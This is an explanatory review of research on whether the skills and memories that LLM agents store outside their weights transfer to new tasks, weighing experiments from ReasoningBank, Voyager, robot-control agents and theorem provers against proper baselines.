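# Do the skills and memories an AI agent accumulates transfer to new tasks?

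## What do agents store, and what counts as transfer?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, using a tool, reading the result and choosing its next action. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, the prompts and any storage. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that encode its abilities, but everyday use doesn't change them. The agent therefore loses what it learned during one task when the next one starts, unless the harness stores it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant that re-reads the same README every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

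Many developers now add a memory, which is text or code that the harness keeps outside the weights and shows to the model on later tasks. A stored procedure, in words or in code, is a skill, and a collection of skills is a skill library. Any improvement in this kind of agent comes from reading what it wrote down earlier. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) describes the hope that an agent whose skills transfer across tasks will become more capable over time. Whether skills do transfer is hard to settle, partly because "improves with experience" can mean several things.

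### From one task to the next

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked two versions of one agent to find the date of a user's first purchase at a web shop. The version without a memory opened the "Recent Orders" table and wrongly reported the date of the latest purchase. The version with a memory had notes from an earlier task that pointed it to the full order history, where it found the right date.

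ReasoningBank is the memory system behind those notes. It works as follows.

1. The agent attempts a task, and the harness records every action and observation. This record is the trajectory.
2. The same model then reads the trajectory and labels it a success or a failure. It does not see the correct answer. On a set of shopping tasks its labels matched the truth 72.7% of the time.
3. A further prompt asks the model to turn the trajectory into at most three notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a body. This step is induction. A success yields a strategy that worked, a failure yields a warning, and the instructions steer the model away from details of one website or query.
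4. The harness adds the notes to a file, next to the task they came from. It never merges or deletes any.
5. When a new task arrives, the harness compares its wording with the wording of all past tasks, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). It picks the most similar past task and fetches the notes from it. This step is retrieval.
6. The notes enter the system prompt, with an instruction to discuss at each step whether to use them.

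Retrieval limits transfer because it matches the new task to past tasks rather than to the notes themselves. A generally useful note therefore reaches a new task only if that task resembles the one that produced the note. Retrieving notes from more past tasks does not solve this. On the shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 49.7% with notes from one past task, and 44.4% with notes from four.

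An older system, Agent Workflow Memory (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), follows the same loop, but the notes the model extracts are workflows, which are short routines that recur across tasks. For example, one instruction was to buy dry cat food on Amazon and have it delivered. The whole errand will rarely come up again, but searching for a product will, so the model writes a workflow for the search alone and replaces "dry cat food" with the placeholder "{product-name}". Each workflow has a description and a series of steps, and each step gives the state of the page, the reasoning and the action. Later workflows can build on earlier ones. On a map website, the agent first wrote a routine for finding a place by name, then extended it into one for getting the place's zip code.

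Agent Workflow Memory runs in two modes. Offline, the model writes all its workflows from a set of training examples and the memory then stays frozen. Online, it starts with no workflows and takes the test tasks one by one. After each task a model judges the attempt, and only an apparent success produces new workflows for the tasks that follow. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, an agent without workflows chooses its action $a$ by

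$$L(q, M, o) \rightarrow a,$$

where $L$ is the language model, $q$ the task, $o$ what the agent currently observes and $M$ a base memory that documents the built-in actions. With a set of workflows $W$ this becomes

$$L(q, M + W, o) \rightarrow a.$$

Nothing else in the expression changes. The workflows act on the result only by being there for the model to read.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, chose Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank as representative of the field when they re-tested its claims, and got much less favourable results than the original papers. They note that Agent Workflow Memory learns only from successes and puts every workflow it has for a website into the prompt, while ReasoningBank also learns from failures and selects what to include. The "AWM" scores that Ouyang and colleagues published are for a modified version of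 Agent Workflow Memory, which they ran with ReasoningBank's retrieval method to isolate the effect of what each system writes down.

### Kinds of stored item

The simplest thing for an agent to store is its full trajectory. Synapse, a system for computer control, retrieves past trajectories and shows them to the model as worked examples. Because these records leave nothing out, they are long. Wang and colleagues also suspect that a complete example makes the agent more likely to click on the same page elements that appear in it.

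ExpeL condenses several trajectories, both successful and failed, into insights, which are general advice in plain language. ReasoningBank's notes are similar. An insight from the first-purchase task might be that a question about all orders needs a complete list. A workflow for the same task would be more concrete: open the account page, open the order history, go to the last page, and read the date.

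Agents can also store skills as code. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by writing programs, with names such as craftStoneShovel and combatZombieWithSword. The agent runs each program, reads the errors and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. The program is added to a library only after a second instance of the model confirms that the task is done. For a new task, the system retrieves the five programs whose descriptions fit best, and new programs can call old ones.

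Most commercial products now use skill folders. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a folder built around one file, SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. At the start, the agent sees only the names and descriptions of its skills. It reads the full instructions when a task seems to call for them, and opens the other files if it needs them. The model therefore chooses what to retrieve, whereas ReasoningBank uses a similarity score.

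In all these forms, the language model still decides each step. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) points out that a retrieved skill or insight is one more input to the model. The model may ignore a good skill or insight, or follow a bad one.

A memory can hold facts as well as procedures. *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts entries into semantic ones, such as where in a simulated house the toilet paper hanger usually is, and procedural ones, such as how to cool an object by putting it in the fridge. Du adds episodic memory, the record of particular events. These types probably differ in how well they transfer. Knowing that a certain online shop puts old orders behind a link is useless at another shop, but the habit of checking whether a list is complete could help on almost any task.

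### From DreamCoder to skill files

The idea of a growing library is older than today's agents. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that alternates between solving problems and "sleeping". During sleep it looks for fragments that recur in its solutions and turns them into new functions, which make later solutions shorter and easier to find. After practising on 109 problems about lists of numbers, it had a library of around 20 operations and could sort a list with five function calls. The same solution takes 32 calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding it by brute-force search would take more than $10^{72}$ years. But DreamCoder also trained a neural network to guide its search, so part of what it learned was stored in the network's weights.

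Voyager (2023) used GPT-4 without further training, stored everything it learned in its library, and reused that library in a newly generated game world. Agent Workflow Memory (2024) and ReasoningBank (2025) used text memories for tasks on websites, and ReasoningBank also used them for software repair.

Anthropic introduced skill folders in October 2025 and made the format an open standard that December. Other companies quickly adopted it. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had added skills to the documentation of Codex, its coding agent, by 20 December, and *Give Your Agents Domain Expertise with Agent Skills in Microsoft Agent Framework* (Menshykh, 2026) announced Microsoft's support in March 2026. People write many of these folders by hand, but Anthropic also advises users to ask its model Claude to record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill. Anthropic hopes that agents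 will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own, and in May 2026 it moved toward this with a feature called "dreaming". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026), agents review recent events and pick out memories worth keeping for future tasks.

### Five claims that sound alike

Suppose an agent has answered the first-purchase question and saved what it learned. A claim that it now does better "with experience" could be based on any of the following tests.

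| Claim | A later task that would test it | What could raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| It does the same task better | The same question about the same account | The stored answer |
| It does a fresh instance better | The same question about another customer's account | The same clicks with a new value |
| It does a different task in the same family better | How much did I spend at this shop last year? | A shared piece of procedure, such as opening the full history |
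| It does a task in another domain better | What was this user's first post on a forum? | A general habit, such as checking that a list is complete |
| Another model does better with the same skills | Any of the above, with a different model reading the notes | Clear notes, or knowledge that the second model lacked |

Transfer here means the change in performance on one task caused by experience from a different task. Improvement from repeating the same task does not count, though it can be useful. A new instance of the same kind of task is a borderline case, and such cases are common in benchmarks. WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on imitation websites, contains many groups of tasks that differ only in the details filled into a shared template. Wang and colleagues noticed that one good workflow could solve a whole group, so they also tested their memory system on a subset with only one task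 from each template. Its advantage over the same harness without it was smaller on this subset, but still substantial.

The label "cross-domain" can overstate how far an agent's memory has transferred. Mind2Web, another web benchmark, has test sets for new tasks, new websites (from Apple's shop to Best Buy's, say) and new domains (from the Macy's shop to the Reddit forum). These labels describe how far the test tasks are from the benchmark's training examples, which an online memory never uses. In online mode, Agent Workflow Memory keeps a separate set of workflows for each website and writes them while it works through the test tasks there. A good score on the cross-domain set may therefore show only that workflows from one Reddit task helped with the next. The offline version carries workflows from the training domains into the new one, so it is the real test of the fourth claim in the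 table.

Whether a skill works with another model or agent is a separate question from whether it helps with a new task. The maintainers of the open standard Agent Skills promise that developers can "build a skill once and use it across any skills-compatible agent." That could be true even if no skill ever helped with a task other than the one it was written for. Voyager gave its skill library to AutoGPT, a different agent design, and found that it helped there. Both designs ran on GPT-4, so the experiment changed the harness but not the model. Auto-Dreamer trains a model to tidy up memories in one simulated environment and then uses that model in two others, where each memory starts out empty. Only the model's skill at keeping notes, which is stored in its weights, moves between environments.

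### The transfer gain

To measure transfer, one runs the same agent twice on the same new tasks, once with its memory and once with an empty one, and subtracts:

$$\text{transfer gain} = \text{score with memory} - \text{score with empty memory}.$$

To test whether stored skills or memories help, an agent must be run with and without them, using the same model, harness, tools and tasks. Lorica (2026) notes in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* that an agent can solve 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them, so a high score alone does not show that it has improved. When Feng and colleagues compare two agent designs, they measure each one with and without skills so that they don't mistake a better design for a better memory.

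The gain is an average, so it can hide tasks on which memory hurts. Suppose a fresh agent solves 50 of 100 new tasks and an agent with memory solves 54, a gain of 4 percentage points. Both agents might solve 44 of the tasks and fail 40. Of the remaining 16, the agent with memory would solve 10 and the fresh agent would solve the other 6. Someone who works mainly on tasks like those 6 would be better off without the memory.

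The memory may not have caused all of those changes. Agents behave somewhat differently on every run, so two runs with an empty memory would also have different outcomes on some tasks. Showing that the memory hurt performance on a particular task requires repeating that task several times with and without the memory.

Skills can raise an agent's average score while lowering its score on some tasks. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark for skill folders, reports that skills curated by people raise scores by an average of 16.6 percentage points, with every combination of model and harness gaining at least 4.1. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills that draws on an earlier round of the benchmark, reports that skills lowered scores on 16 of 84 tasks, by as much as 39.3 points. In that round, models scored 1.3 points lower with skills they wrote themselves than with no skills. The gain from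 human-curated skills therefore shows that agents can use good instructions, but not that they can write them from their own experience.

### Why the answer matters

Companies already market memory as self-improvement. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) presents dreaming as a way for agents to "improve over time", and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* cites a customer, Rakuten, whose agents cut first-pass errors by 97%. That drop could come entirely from jobs that recur in nearly the same form, in which case it would be little evidence of how the agents handle a new kind of job.

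Memory also takes computation on every task, whether or not it helps. Ouyang and colleagues report that an agent used about 50,800 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task without memory and about 53,100 with ReasoningBank. The notes slightly reduced the tokens used for the task itself, but judging the attempts and writing new notes took more tokens than this saved. With Agent Workflow Memory, the total was about 59,400, 17% more than without memory. In *SimSkill*, Bie (2026) built an agent for traffic simulation, tried it with three models, and found that memory did not help every model or reliably lower the cost of running them.

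A company that evaluates an agent before deployment usually tests it with an empty memory. After some months of use, the agent has the same weights but works from a prompt full of notes that no tester has read. Positive transfer from those notes can let it do things that the test did not reveal, and negative transfer can make it fail at things that it passed. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Chen, 2026), models rewrote expert skills for thirty rounds, and agents that used the results scored 15 points lower on average on SkillsBench. The models had no tasks or feedback to learn from, so a working agent may well fare better.

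## What is the best evidence that stored skills help on unseen tasks?

The strongest result so far comes from an agent that controls a simulated robot. On household tasks it had never practised, it succeeded 4.7% of the time with an empty skill library and 30.5% of the time with skills from 90 other tasks. Several other experiments from 2026 also found gains on new tasks, but either the gains were smaller or the test tasks were much closer to the ones that had produced the skills.

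### Voyager in a new world

Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, set the pattern for these tests. After it had explored one world and built a library of programs, its developers emptied its inventory, moved it to a newly generated world, and gave it four goals: make a diamond pickaxe, make a golden sword, make a compass, and fill a bucket with lava. It had three attempts at each goal, with at most 50 rounds of prompting per attempt, and succeeded in all 12 attempts.

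Three other agents, ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, failed every attempt, but they differ from Voyager in much more than memory. Comparing Voyager with and without its library is more useful. Without the library, Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts and took about 30 rounds on average, compared with about 19 for the full system. The library made Voyager faster, but it could barely raise a success rate that was already so high. AutoGPT, which never succeeded on its own, succeeded four times with Voyager's library.

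Twelve attempts is a very small sample, and the four goals were close to what the agent had already done. All four need iron, so a stored program for mining or smelting iron is useful for each.

### Skills from 90 robot tasks

In *ASPIRE*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that controls a robot by writing Python programs. When a program fails, the agent inspects a log of every perception, planning and movement call, then rewrites the program and tries again. In one case, the robot detected a radio on a table but never reached it. The log showed that the agent kept choosing a destination within about 20 cm of the table edge, which the planner rejected as a collision risk. Approaching from another angle solved the problem.

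The agent stores such a fix as a skill, which includes the symptom, when the fix applies, the fix itself and sometimes a code sketch. A second agent must reproduce the success before the skill enters the library.

To test transfer, Lu and colleagues saved the library after 25, 50 and 90 short tasks and tried each version on ten longer tasks, such as turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it. Each long task came in two altered forms, one with the objects moved and one with a changed goal. The agent wrote one program for each of the 20 cases and ran it in 50 different layouts. It could not debug the program, retry or add to the library.

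| Tasks behind the library | Objects moved | Goal changed | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| 25 | 5.6% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
| 50 | 13.8% | 29.2% | 21.5% |
| 90 | 22.6% | 38.3% | 30.5% |

The right baseline is the top row, which shows the same agent running the same model (Claude Opus 4.6) with an empty library. The paper's abstract instead compares 31% with 4%, but that 4% comes from an older system with a different design. The two baselines happen to be nearly equal.

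The steady rise with library size suggests that the content of the skills matters, but results for individual tasks are much less steady. Of the 20 cases, nine improved with the full library, nine stayed at zero and two got worse. Those two were the only cases in which the agent had any success with an empty library. In one, involving a soup can and tomato sauce, success went from 78% to 68%, then 2%, then 70% as the library grew.

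Swings like that are likely when all 50 results depend on one program. The test has 1,000 runs per library, but only 20 programs. If the 20 cases count as the sample, the gain of about 26 points has a standard error of about 9. Some gain is very likely, but its size is uncertain, and the smooth climb in the table may be partly due to luck.

Many of the skills probably describe the simulator and its tools rather than household chores. The advice about table edges, for example, describes how the planner behaves. That would still count as transfer, but the skills might not help on other equipment. Lu and colleagues tested this by giving three of the simulator skills to an agent that programs a real two-armed robot, with different hardware and a different programming interface. With the skills, the agent lifted a soda can in 19 of 20 attempts, up from 13, and opened and pushed a drawer in 11,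 up from none. It placed a bowl on a plate every time with or without the skill. It also used fewer tokens on all three tasks. But each skill came from the same chore in simulation, so the experiment tested transfer to a new robot rather than to a new task.

Skills from other tasks are also a weak substitute for practice on the task itself. When a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, could debug its programs on practice layouts of each long task, it reached 97.9% on the same set. The newer model and the practice each account for some of that difference.

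A similar experiment with more recent models had mixed results. *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) paired up the ten long tasks in their original form. One pair was putting two cans in a basket and putting cheese and butter in a basket. Another was putting a bowl in a drawer and putting a book in a desk caddy. For each task, the agent received one skill learned on the other task in the pair. First-attempt successes rose from 15 to 22 out of 50 with GPT-5.6 Sol, but fell from 30 to 28 with Claude Opus 5.

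Both models finished sooner on average, Sol in 66 minutes instead of 86 and Opus in 44 instead of 77. These averages include failed runs, so giving up early also lowers them. Xie and colleagues highlight larger gains of 12.5 to 25 points in first-attempt success, but in those runs every agent had a skill learned on the same task it was attempting, and only the starting positions were new.

### New instances of familiar tasks

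The largest gains come from tests on tasks similar to the ones the agent learned from. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory system called Anchor on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, and on WebShop, an imitation online shop. Anchor wrote its notes during 200 ALFWorld tasks and 400 WebShop tasks. It was then tested, with its memory frozen, on 402 other ALFWorld tasks and 4,055 other WebShop instructions.

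Anchor tries out each note before storing it. After a task, the model picks up to five decisions that mattered, labels each one good or bad, and writes a note about it. The system then returns to the moment of the decision and asks the model to choose again, with and without the note. Let $P$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the available actions without the note, and $P^{m}$ the probabilities with it. If $a$ is the action the agent originally took, the system calculates

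$$M = D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, P^{m}), \qquad \Delta p = P^{m}(a) - P(a).$$

$M$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits when two distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no overlap. It measures how much the note shifts the model's action probabilities, and $\Delta p$ shows whether the shift favours the original action. A note about a good decision must have $M \geq 0.05$, raise the probability of $a$ by at least 0.04 and leave $a$ as the top choice. A note about a bad decision must have $M \geq 0.12$ and either lower the probability of $a$ by at least 0.10 or make some other action the top choice.

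With Qwen3.5-27B, the agent solved 61.2% of the held-out ALFWorld tasks without memory and 73.4% when it stored every note. Screening the notes only by the size of their effect raised this to 74.9%, and also screening by the direction of the effect raised it to 96.3%. On WebShop, the mean score rose from 46.0 without memory to 73.5 with the full system.

The increase from 73.4% to 96.3% is some of the best evidence that the content of a memory matters. Extra prompting can't easily explain it, because both agents wrote notes in the same way and read them in the same harness, and the better agent had 41% fewer notes.

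The test tasks were similar to the source tasks, though. ALFWorld has six families of task, such as cleaning or heating an object, and Anchor's retrieval favours notes from the same family. An agent might learn to heat a mug in one kitchen and then have to heat an egg in another. The 402 test tasks also probably include only 134 distinct ones. Each family has exactly three times as many test tasks as it does in ALFWorld's standard set of 134 tasks in unfamiliar rooms, which suggests that the agent went through that set three times.

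Yin and colleagues also ran nine other memory systems, and with the same model four of them did worse on ALFWorld than no memory, so the result doesn't show that memory in general helps. The worst, Mem0, solved 11.9% of the tasks. It solved 89% of the tasks in one family and none in the other five, so its score seems to reflect a poor fit with the test harness more than the value of what it stores.

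*MIRIX-2.0* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain on ALFWorld. The system reviews each finished session and turns it into skills. For example, it revises its shopping routine after a failed purchase. With GPT-6 Luna, the agent succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 69.4% without memory and 73.6% with Agent Workflow Memory.

*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) kept the kind of task fixed and changed its size. The benchmark has 21 families of tasks, each at several levels of difficulty. An easy task might ask for a report on three code repositories with three tool calls for each, and the hard version would have five repositories with five calls for each. A skill here is a short program that bundles several tool calls. The agents built skills at one level and then used them at another without being able to change them.

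| Model | Direction | Solved without skills | Solved with skills | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Easy to hard | 20 of 21 | 21 of 21 | −19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hard to easy | 60 of 63 | 60 of 63 | −35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Easy to hard | 16 of 21 | 19 of 21 | −41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hard to easy | 55 of 63 | 60 of 63 | −35% |

Agents without skills had to make tool calls one at a time, so part of the benefit may come from bundling calls rather than from past experience. In the benchmark's main experiment, where agents could write skills as they worked, Claude solved 20 of the 21 hard tasks and Gemini 17 of 19. Agents that started with a library of skills from the easy tasks did about as well.

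### Office work and the limits of a job role

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) introduces AFTER, a benchmark much closer to the work companies want agents to do than robots and simulated kitchens are. It has 382 workplace tasks for six job roles, from project manager to infrastructure engineer, and 22 skills, such as handling PDF files or writing database queries. Each task comes with the skills it needs, so poor retrieval can't affect the results.

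Their headline numbers are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. The first is an average gain of 2.8 points across 13 models from adding a skill to the prompt. None of those skills came from an agent's experience. Each topic had two versions of the skill, one adapted by hand from public sources and one drafted by a language model as a general reference. The 2.8-point average uses whichever version did better for each model. Separately, the model-written skills raised scores by about 2.7 points and the handcrafted ones by almost nothing.

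The second number is a further gain of 5.2 points after a coding agent revised the handcrafted skills once. But the detailed results show gains of 3.7, 6.7 and 3.8 points for three models, an average of 4.7. These results cover 111 tasks, and Belikova and colleagues do not say that those tasks were separate from the ones that guided the revision. The gain may therefore include improvement on tasks the coding agent had already seen.

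A smaller experiment in the same paper does use held-out tasks. Five systems revised the skills for PDFs, spreadsheets and slides after seeing runs from one or five source tasks. The table shows the change in the share of checks passed on held-out tasks, relative to the handcrafted skills.

| System | After one source task | After five source tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | +0.4 | +8.3 |
| Hermes | −1.4 | +18.0 |
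| Memento | +0.1 | +2.0 |
| MemP | +2.5 | 0.0 |
| EvoSkill | −2.7 | −3.9 |

The average change on held-out tasks was about zero after one source task and about 5 points after five. Improvement on the source tasks poorly predicted the change on new ones. For example, EvoSkill gained 14.9 points on its single source task but lost 2.7 points on the held-out tasks.

A skill revised for one job can also lower performance on another job's tasks. A PDF skill revised on project managers' tasks gained 11.7 points on other project managers' tasks, and one revised on data scientists' tasks gained 6.2 points on other data scientists' tasks. When the two roles swapped skills, performance fell by 4.8 points in one direction and 7.5 in the other. Belikova and colleagues suggest that, from the same file, a project manager needs an executive summary while a data scientist needs data to load into an analysis.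 They show this result only for the PDF skill, so it may not hold for other skills, but it does show that two tasks can share a file format and a skill name and still need different procedures.

### From one search benchmark to another

EvoSkill did badly in that comparison but did better in its own paper. In *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026), one agent studies another agent's failures and proposes a skill, and a third agent writes it. All three ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The system keeps a skill only if it helps on a separate set of validation questions. On SealQA, a benchmark of factual questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 26.6% to 38.7%.

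They then took one of the resulting skills, unchanged, to BrowseComp, a different benchmark of hard web-browsing questions. Accuracy on a sample of 128 questions rose from 43.5% to 48.8%, a difference of about seven questions. For two independent runs of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, which is larger than the gain. Running both versions on the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but ruling out chance would still take repeated runs.

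Another possible explanation is that the skill makes the agent do more work. It requires the agent to list every reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous term and search for each one, to check at least three independent sources, and to try at least three differently worded queries before giving up. This is sensible advice for almost any research question, which is why it could transfer so easily. Alzubi and colleagues report no run in which an agent without the skill searched equally hard, so a baseline with the same amount of compute might close some or all of the gap.

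If the gain is real, it may still be useful. For example, an agent might learn from its mistakes that it gives up too early. But a person could have put the same advice in one sentence of the prompt, without any system for accumulating experience.

### How far did the skills travel?

The table ranks the experiments by how much the test tasks differ from the source tasks, with the largest difference first. The last column gives each experiment's main check on whether agents did better only because they put more effort into the test.

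| Step from source to test | Experiment | Protection against extra effort |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of work, different benchmark | Alzubi and colleagues | None; the skill itself asks for more searching |
| Same file type, different job role | Belikova and colleagues | Hardly needed, since performance fell |
| New goals with familiar objects or materials | Lu and colleagues | One program per case, no retries |
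| New goals with familiar objects or materials | Xie and colleagues | First attempts counted separately |
| New goals with familiar objects or materials | Voyager | Same limit of 50 rounds |
| New tasks from the same families | Yin and colleagues | Comparison with unfiltered notes |
| New tasks from the same families | Huang and colleagues | Comparison with other memory systems |
| Same job with more or fewer items | Chen and colleagues | Token use fell |

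The order is partly a matter of judgement. SealQA and BrowseComp are different benchmarks, but an agent does much the same thing in both, searching the web and deciding what to believe. The robot experiment could reasonably come first, because its long tasks require the agent to combine steps in new ways. None of these experiments tested skills on an unrelated kind of work, such as using skills learned from shopping for debugging. They therefore provide almost no support for the fourth claim in the previous section, that experience in one domain helps in another.

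The robot experiment is the most convincing because its test tasks were fairly different from the tasks the skills came from, and it had a good control. The agent with skills from 90 tasks and the agent with none each had one chance to write each program. The first agent's prompt was longer, however, so a stricter test would also include an agent given a library of the same length filled with general programming advice. Yin and colleagues come closer to that control because their weaker agent also had plenty of notes to read, but their test tasks were more similar to earlier ones.

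In another experiment by Lu and colleagues, gains from practice could easily be mistaken for transfer. After completing a set of 20 tasks, their agent retried five on which it had scored poorly, now with the full library. Its success rate across all 20 tasks rose from 74.6% to 82.2%. But the agent could also debug its programs for those five tasks again, so its scores on some of them would probably have improved even with an empty library.

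### Skills that pass between models

Some of the most impressive results in these papers come from giving one model's skills to another. Xie and colleagues took skills written by four stronger models and gave them to Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Its first-attempt success on the ten household tasks rose from 12% to between 42% and 66%, depending on which model wrote the skills. On a real robot, skills from GPT-6 Astra raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 13.3% to 70.0%.

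These gains are far larger than those Xie and colleagues found when they moved skills between tasks. But each skill came from the same task that the weaker model then attempted. For Kimi K3, one of the five starting layouts was the one on which the stronger model had built the skill. The stronger model had worked out how to do the task and written instructions that the weaker one could follow. This is useful to a company that wants to pay for an expensive model once and run a cheaper one afterwards. These results don't show whether either model could use the skill on a different task.

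Chen and colleagues ran a similar exchange among four models on eight hard tasks. With skills written by Claude, all four models solved every task and used 54% to 81% fewer tokens. With skills written by Minimax, the change in token use ranged from an 18% decrease to a 48% increase. The quality of the writing clearly mattered, but again the models using the skills worked on tasks that the writers had already done.

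Belikova and colleagues compared skills built from one model's runs with skills built from several models' runs. Skills from several models led to 73.1% accuracy on test tasks, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills from a single model. This is closer to evidence of transfer, because the benchmark keeps its test tasks separate from the ones used for revision. But the study compares two ways of writing a skill and doesn't include an agent with an empty memory. Skills from mixed runs could do better because they fit more tasks, because they suit more models, or because the writer had more examples to work from.

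## Do agents reuse the tools they save, or does extra computation explain the gain?

An agent with a memory can beat an agent without one just because it uses more computation. Writing, checking and reading stored items all take computation, and a model that gets more of it usually solves more problems. Researchers have examined this most closely in two systems for mathematics, LEGO-Prover and TroVE. Each saved tools and scored higher than a baseline that saved nothing. But neither reused its mathematical tools on another problem more than a handful of times, and most of the advantage disappeared once the baseline had the same amount of computation.

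### LEGO-Prover and its lemmas

*LEGO-Prover* (Wang, Xin and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to translate ordinary mathematical proofs into the formal language of Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. Isabelle accepts only proofs in this language, which take far more work to write than ordinary ones. The system saves lemmas, the smaller results that a proof relies on, so that later proofs can reuse them.

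Two components, a prover and an evolver, run side by side and share one library. The prover handles each problem as follows.

1. The model rewrites the ordinary proof as a series of short steps and proposes lemmas that might help, without proving them. These proposals are requests.
2. The system retrieves four to six stored lemmas that resemble the requests or the problem.
3. The model writes a full Isabelle proof, in which it can copy the retrieved lemmas or add its own.
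4. Isabelle checks the result. Lemmas that pass go into the library, and lemmas that fail become new requests.

Meanwhile, the evolver tries to prove the outstanding requests. It also rewrites stored lemmas to make them more widely useful, for example by replacing a particular number with a variable. It produced 89% of the 22,532 lemmas in the library.

miniF2F is a set of 488 problems at the level of school mathematics competitions, half for validation and half for testing. LEGO-Prover solved 50.0% of the test half, with 100 attempts per problem and human-written proofs to translate. The best earlier system had solved 45.5%.

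Wang, Xin and colleagues ran the system without its library to show that the library was responsible for the gain. On the validation half, after 50 attempts per problem, the full system had solved 50.4% of the problems and the reduced system 47.1%, a difference of eight problems. But the reduced system also lacked the evolver, which accounted for eight of every eleven processes, so it lost a great deal of computation as well as the stored lemmas.

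They also read 135 successful proofs and found that 24% drew on a retrieved lemma, about half by copying it and half by imitating it. That percentage measures use, but a library needs lemmas to be reused across problems. If the prover requests a lemma for one problem, the evolver proves it, and the prover then puts it into the proof of that same problem, the lemma was useful but was just part of the work on that problem.

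### TroVE and its toolbox

In *TROVE*, Wang, Neubig and Fried (2024) had a model answer questions by writing Python programs. To work out how fast a quantity changed, a program might look up two cells in a table, subtract one from the other and divide. A stored function called calc_rate_of_change does this in one call, which leaves less room for mistakes.

For each question, the model writes 15 programs. Five import functions from the toolbox, five create a new function, and five use only ordinary Python. The system runs all 15, discards any that crash, and takes the most common answer, breaking ties in favor of the program with the fewest operations. It never has access to the correct answer. If the winning program created a new function, the system adds that function to the toolbox.

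Every 200 questions, the system deletes functions it has used fewer than $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10} n$ times, where $n$ is the number of questions so far. After 200 questions the threshold is about 1.15, so a function must have been used at least twice to be kept.

On 3,201 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition-style questions, TroVE answered about 20% correctly, while a baseline that wrote programs without a toolbox answered about 12% correctly. Both used CodeLlama, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, and each score is from the best of five runs.

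### Counting second uses

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked how often either system reused a tool. For LEGO-Prover, they had the original logs of every successful proof from four runs. Of more than 20,000 lemmas, only 1,233 were ever given to the prover during a successful attempt. One appeared word for word in the proofs of two different problems, and none appeared in three.

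They also searched for the lemmas' names, because a model might copy a lemma but change the spacing or a comment. Six names appeared in two proofs each, and again none appeared in three.

TroVE's logs were not public, so researchers reran it and got accuracy within 2 points of the original. Its final toolboxes held 15 learned functions, with none for four of the seven subjects in MATH. Only two of the 15 helped produce a correct answer after their first use. A test for perfect squares did so once and a test for prime numbers twice, for a total of three successful reuses in 3,201 questions. Python's mathematics libraries already include a test for primes, so even these reuses saved the model little work.

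They then removed sharing from both systems. In the altered LEGO-Prover, each problem had its own private library, so a lemma could help only with the problem it came from. In each of two trials on 12 problems, the altered system solved one fewer than the original. This experiment was too small to settle much, because the library's claimed benefit of 3.3 percentage points would amount to less than half a problem in 12, and a library has little to share among so few problems.

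In a larger experiment on TroVE, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues turned off the mode that imports saved tools but kept the total at 15 programs per question. They ran this version five times on four of the subjects. Accuracy rose on three of them, and the gain was significant on two. In number theory, it rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. On the three subjects that improved, programs that imported tools had helped less than the same number of programs written from scratch.

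### Copying with changes

A stored proof can help a model even if the model doesn't copy it. The model might adapt a lemma the way a programmer often edits an old script until little of the original remains. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) calls this soft reuse, as opposed to direct reuse, and introduces a way to measure it.

They start from edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Insertions are free in their version, because a finished proof should contain more than the lemma. If $L$ is the lemma and $P$ the proof, the score comes to

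$$\text{soft use}(L,P) = \frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(L,P)|}{|L|},$$

where LCS is the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order. Take a toy lemma of seven tokens, "x * x ≥ 0 by simp", and a long proof that never mentions x but contains "y * y ≥ 0 by simp". Five of the seven tokens match, so the score is 5/7, or about 0.71. An exact copy scores 1.

One of their real examples asks for a proof that

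$$(2+3)(2^2+3^2)(2^4+3^4)\cdots(2^{64}+3^{64}) = 3^{128}-2^{128}.$$

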